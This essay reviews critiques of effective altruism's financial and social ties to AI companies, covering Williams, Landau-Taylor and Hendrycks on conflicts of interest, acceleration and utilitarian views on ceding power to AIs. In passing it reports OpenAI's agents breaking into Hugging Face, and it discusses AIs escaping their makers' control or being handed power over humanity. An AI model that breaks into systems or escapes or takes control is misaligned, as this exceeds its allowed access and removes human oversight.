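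### Williams on opposing the companies

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies to oppose them and too willing to let AI take over from people. Williams wants "humanists" to lead instead. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers the day Anthropic went public. The Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy has funded, launched the magazine, so this criticism comes from inside the field rather than from the AI industry's defenders.

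The size of the financial conflict is uncertain. Bass (2026), in a hostile post on X, claims that Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. If that is right, and if a ban would wipe out 80% of Anthropic's value, a campaign that raised the chance of a ban by one percentage point would cost Good Ventures about $62 million in expectation, on top of any grant. A donor convinced that a ban would save humanity should accept that loss gladly. The loss is more likely to sway a donor who is unsure, as many people in this debate are.

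Bass also says that METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, is "on Anthropic's payroll". The post's only evidence is that METR's funders own Anthropic shares. METR said publicly in October that Anthropic's risk report was far from adequate. Stan raises a more careful worry about where the money for independent scrutiny comes from. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If AI companies' shares collapsed, groups like Redwood could lose funding. Chen, who writes from inside the movement, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily invested in AI.

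Many people close to the movement criticise Anthropic. Encode AI, which takes money from funders near effective altruism, argued with the company over its draft AI bill. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called the bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. Steven Adler of Guidelight told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of Anthropic's flotation, more than 100 protesters, including Jacob Coxon, stood outside its headquarters and demanded a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI.

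So the movement still speaks out despite these ties. But Williams is writing about stopping the company, which would cost investors much more than criticising a bill does. MIRI, which does want a ban, received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy, but those grants began years before Anthropic existed. Recent grants to campaigns for a halt would be better evidence that funders are willing to act against their own investments.

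Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers a broader charge, that the companies invented the danger for profit. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe. He adds that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. The second point is stronger, because people cannot have been paid for earlier warnings with money they only stood to make later. But it does not answer Williams's complaint, because money can affect what people are willing to do about a danger without changing what they believe about it.

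### Landau-Taylor on speeding AI up

Landau-Taylor makes a harsher charge in Palladium, a nonprofit magazine about governance. He argues that the safety movement inspired people to build superintelligence by telling them it was possible and immensely powerful. In 2015 Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety connected with a conference, and months later they helped found OpenAI. From 2015 the heads of AI companies also recruited staff at EA Global conferences, with the approval of the movement's leaders.

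Landau-Taylor says this was foreseeable. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, whether raising awareness might speed up AI. He says both thought it might, and neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that harm. This account relies on his memory of two conversations, but later events are consistent with it.

The movement clearly helped to start three leading AI companies, but it is much harder to say how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, without the movement's help, and Meta and several Chinese companies have built strong models without founders tied to the movement. Had the movement not existed, other companies might lead the field today, and the field might be a year or several years behind where it is now.

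Anthropic defends itself by arguing that safety-minded people should be at the frontier. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top", in which firms compete to be safe as well as successful. The argument makes sense if powerful AI would arrive at about the same time without Anthropic. But if each new competitor pushes the others to move faster, Anthropic has to improve their behaviour enough to make up for the lost time. Anthropic made the same argument when it was small. Now that it is worth over a trillion dollars, it has more power to set standards but also more to lose by slowing down.

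Landau-Taylor's other objections are weaker. He argues that a delay would not help because American institutions are getting worse at handling hard problems, but a delay would also give researchers more time, even if those institutions kept declining. In January 2025 he saw no reason to expect superintelligence soon. Progress since then, including AI's growing role in AI research, has provided several reasons to expect it soon, though none establishes when it will arrive.

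### Hendrycks on utilitarians at AI companies

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, fears what some of the people building AI want. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he criticises total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing, no matter who has it. If AIs could feel far more pleasure than people from the same resources, this view would favour giving those resources to AIs. Bostrom and Carl Shulman have discussed a compromise in which such AIs receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%.

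Hendrycks worries most about cases where no compromise is available. Suppose that human control guarantees a future with 20% of the greatest possible wellbeing, while handing power to AIs offers a 50% chance of all of it and a 50% chance that humans die out and nothing good replaces them. Someone who maximises expected wellbeing would hand over power, because the expected value is 50% rather than 20%. Bankman-Fried's willingness to keep betting the world on a coin toss followed the same reasoning.

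The example shows what the theory could recommend, but Hendrycks has little evidence that people at AI companies would follow it. He cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. This is one person's guess about the whole profession and isn't specific to effective altruists or people with power. Hendrycks also lists marriages and shared houses, including the past marriage of Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, to William MacAskill. Like the Stanford Review's list of contacts, these ties aren't evidence of what anyone would choose. Hendrycks acknowledges that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

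Utilitarians also have their own reasons to fear losing control of AI. An AI that escaped its makers' control might fill the universe with something that feels nothing, which a utilitarian would consider a disaster. And if humans and happy AIs can coexist, a utilitarian would lose almost nothing by keeping 0.01% of resources for humans.

Hendrycks has interests on more than one side. *The Prophet from Missouri* (2025) quotes critics who point to $6.6 million in funding from effective altruist organisations and to his role as a paid adviser to xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, though he says the pay was a token dollar. He wants the government to block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" at AI companies once AI can do most AI research. This proposal deserves more suspicion than his motives, because it would require officials to decide which moral philosophies an engineer may hold.
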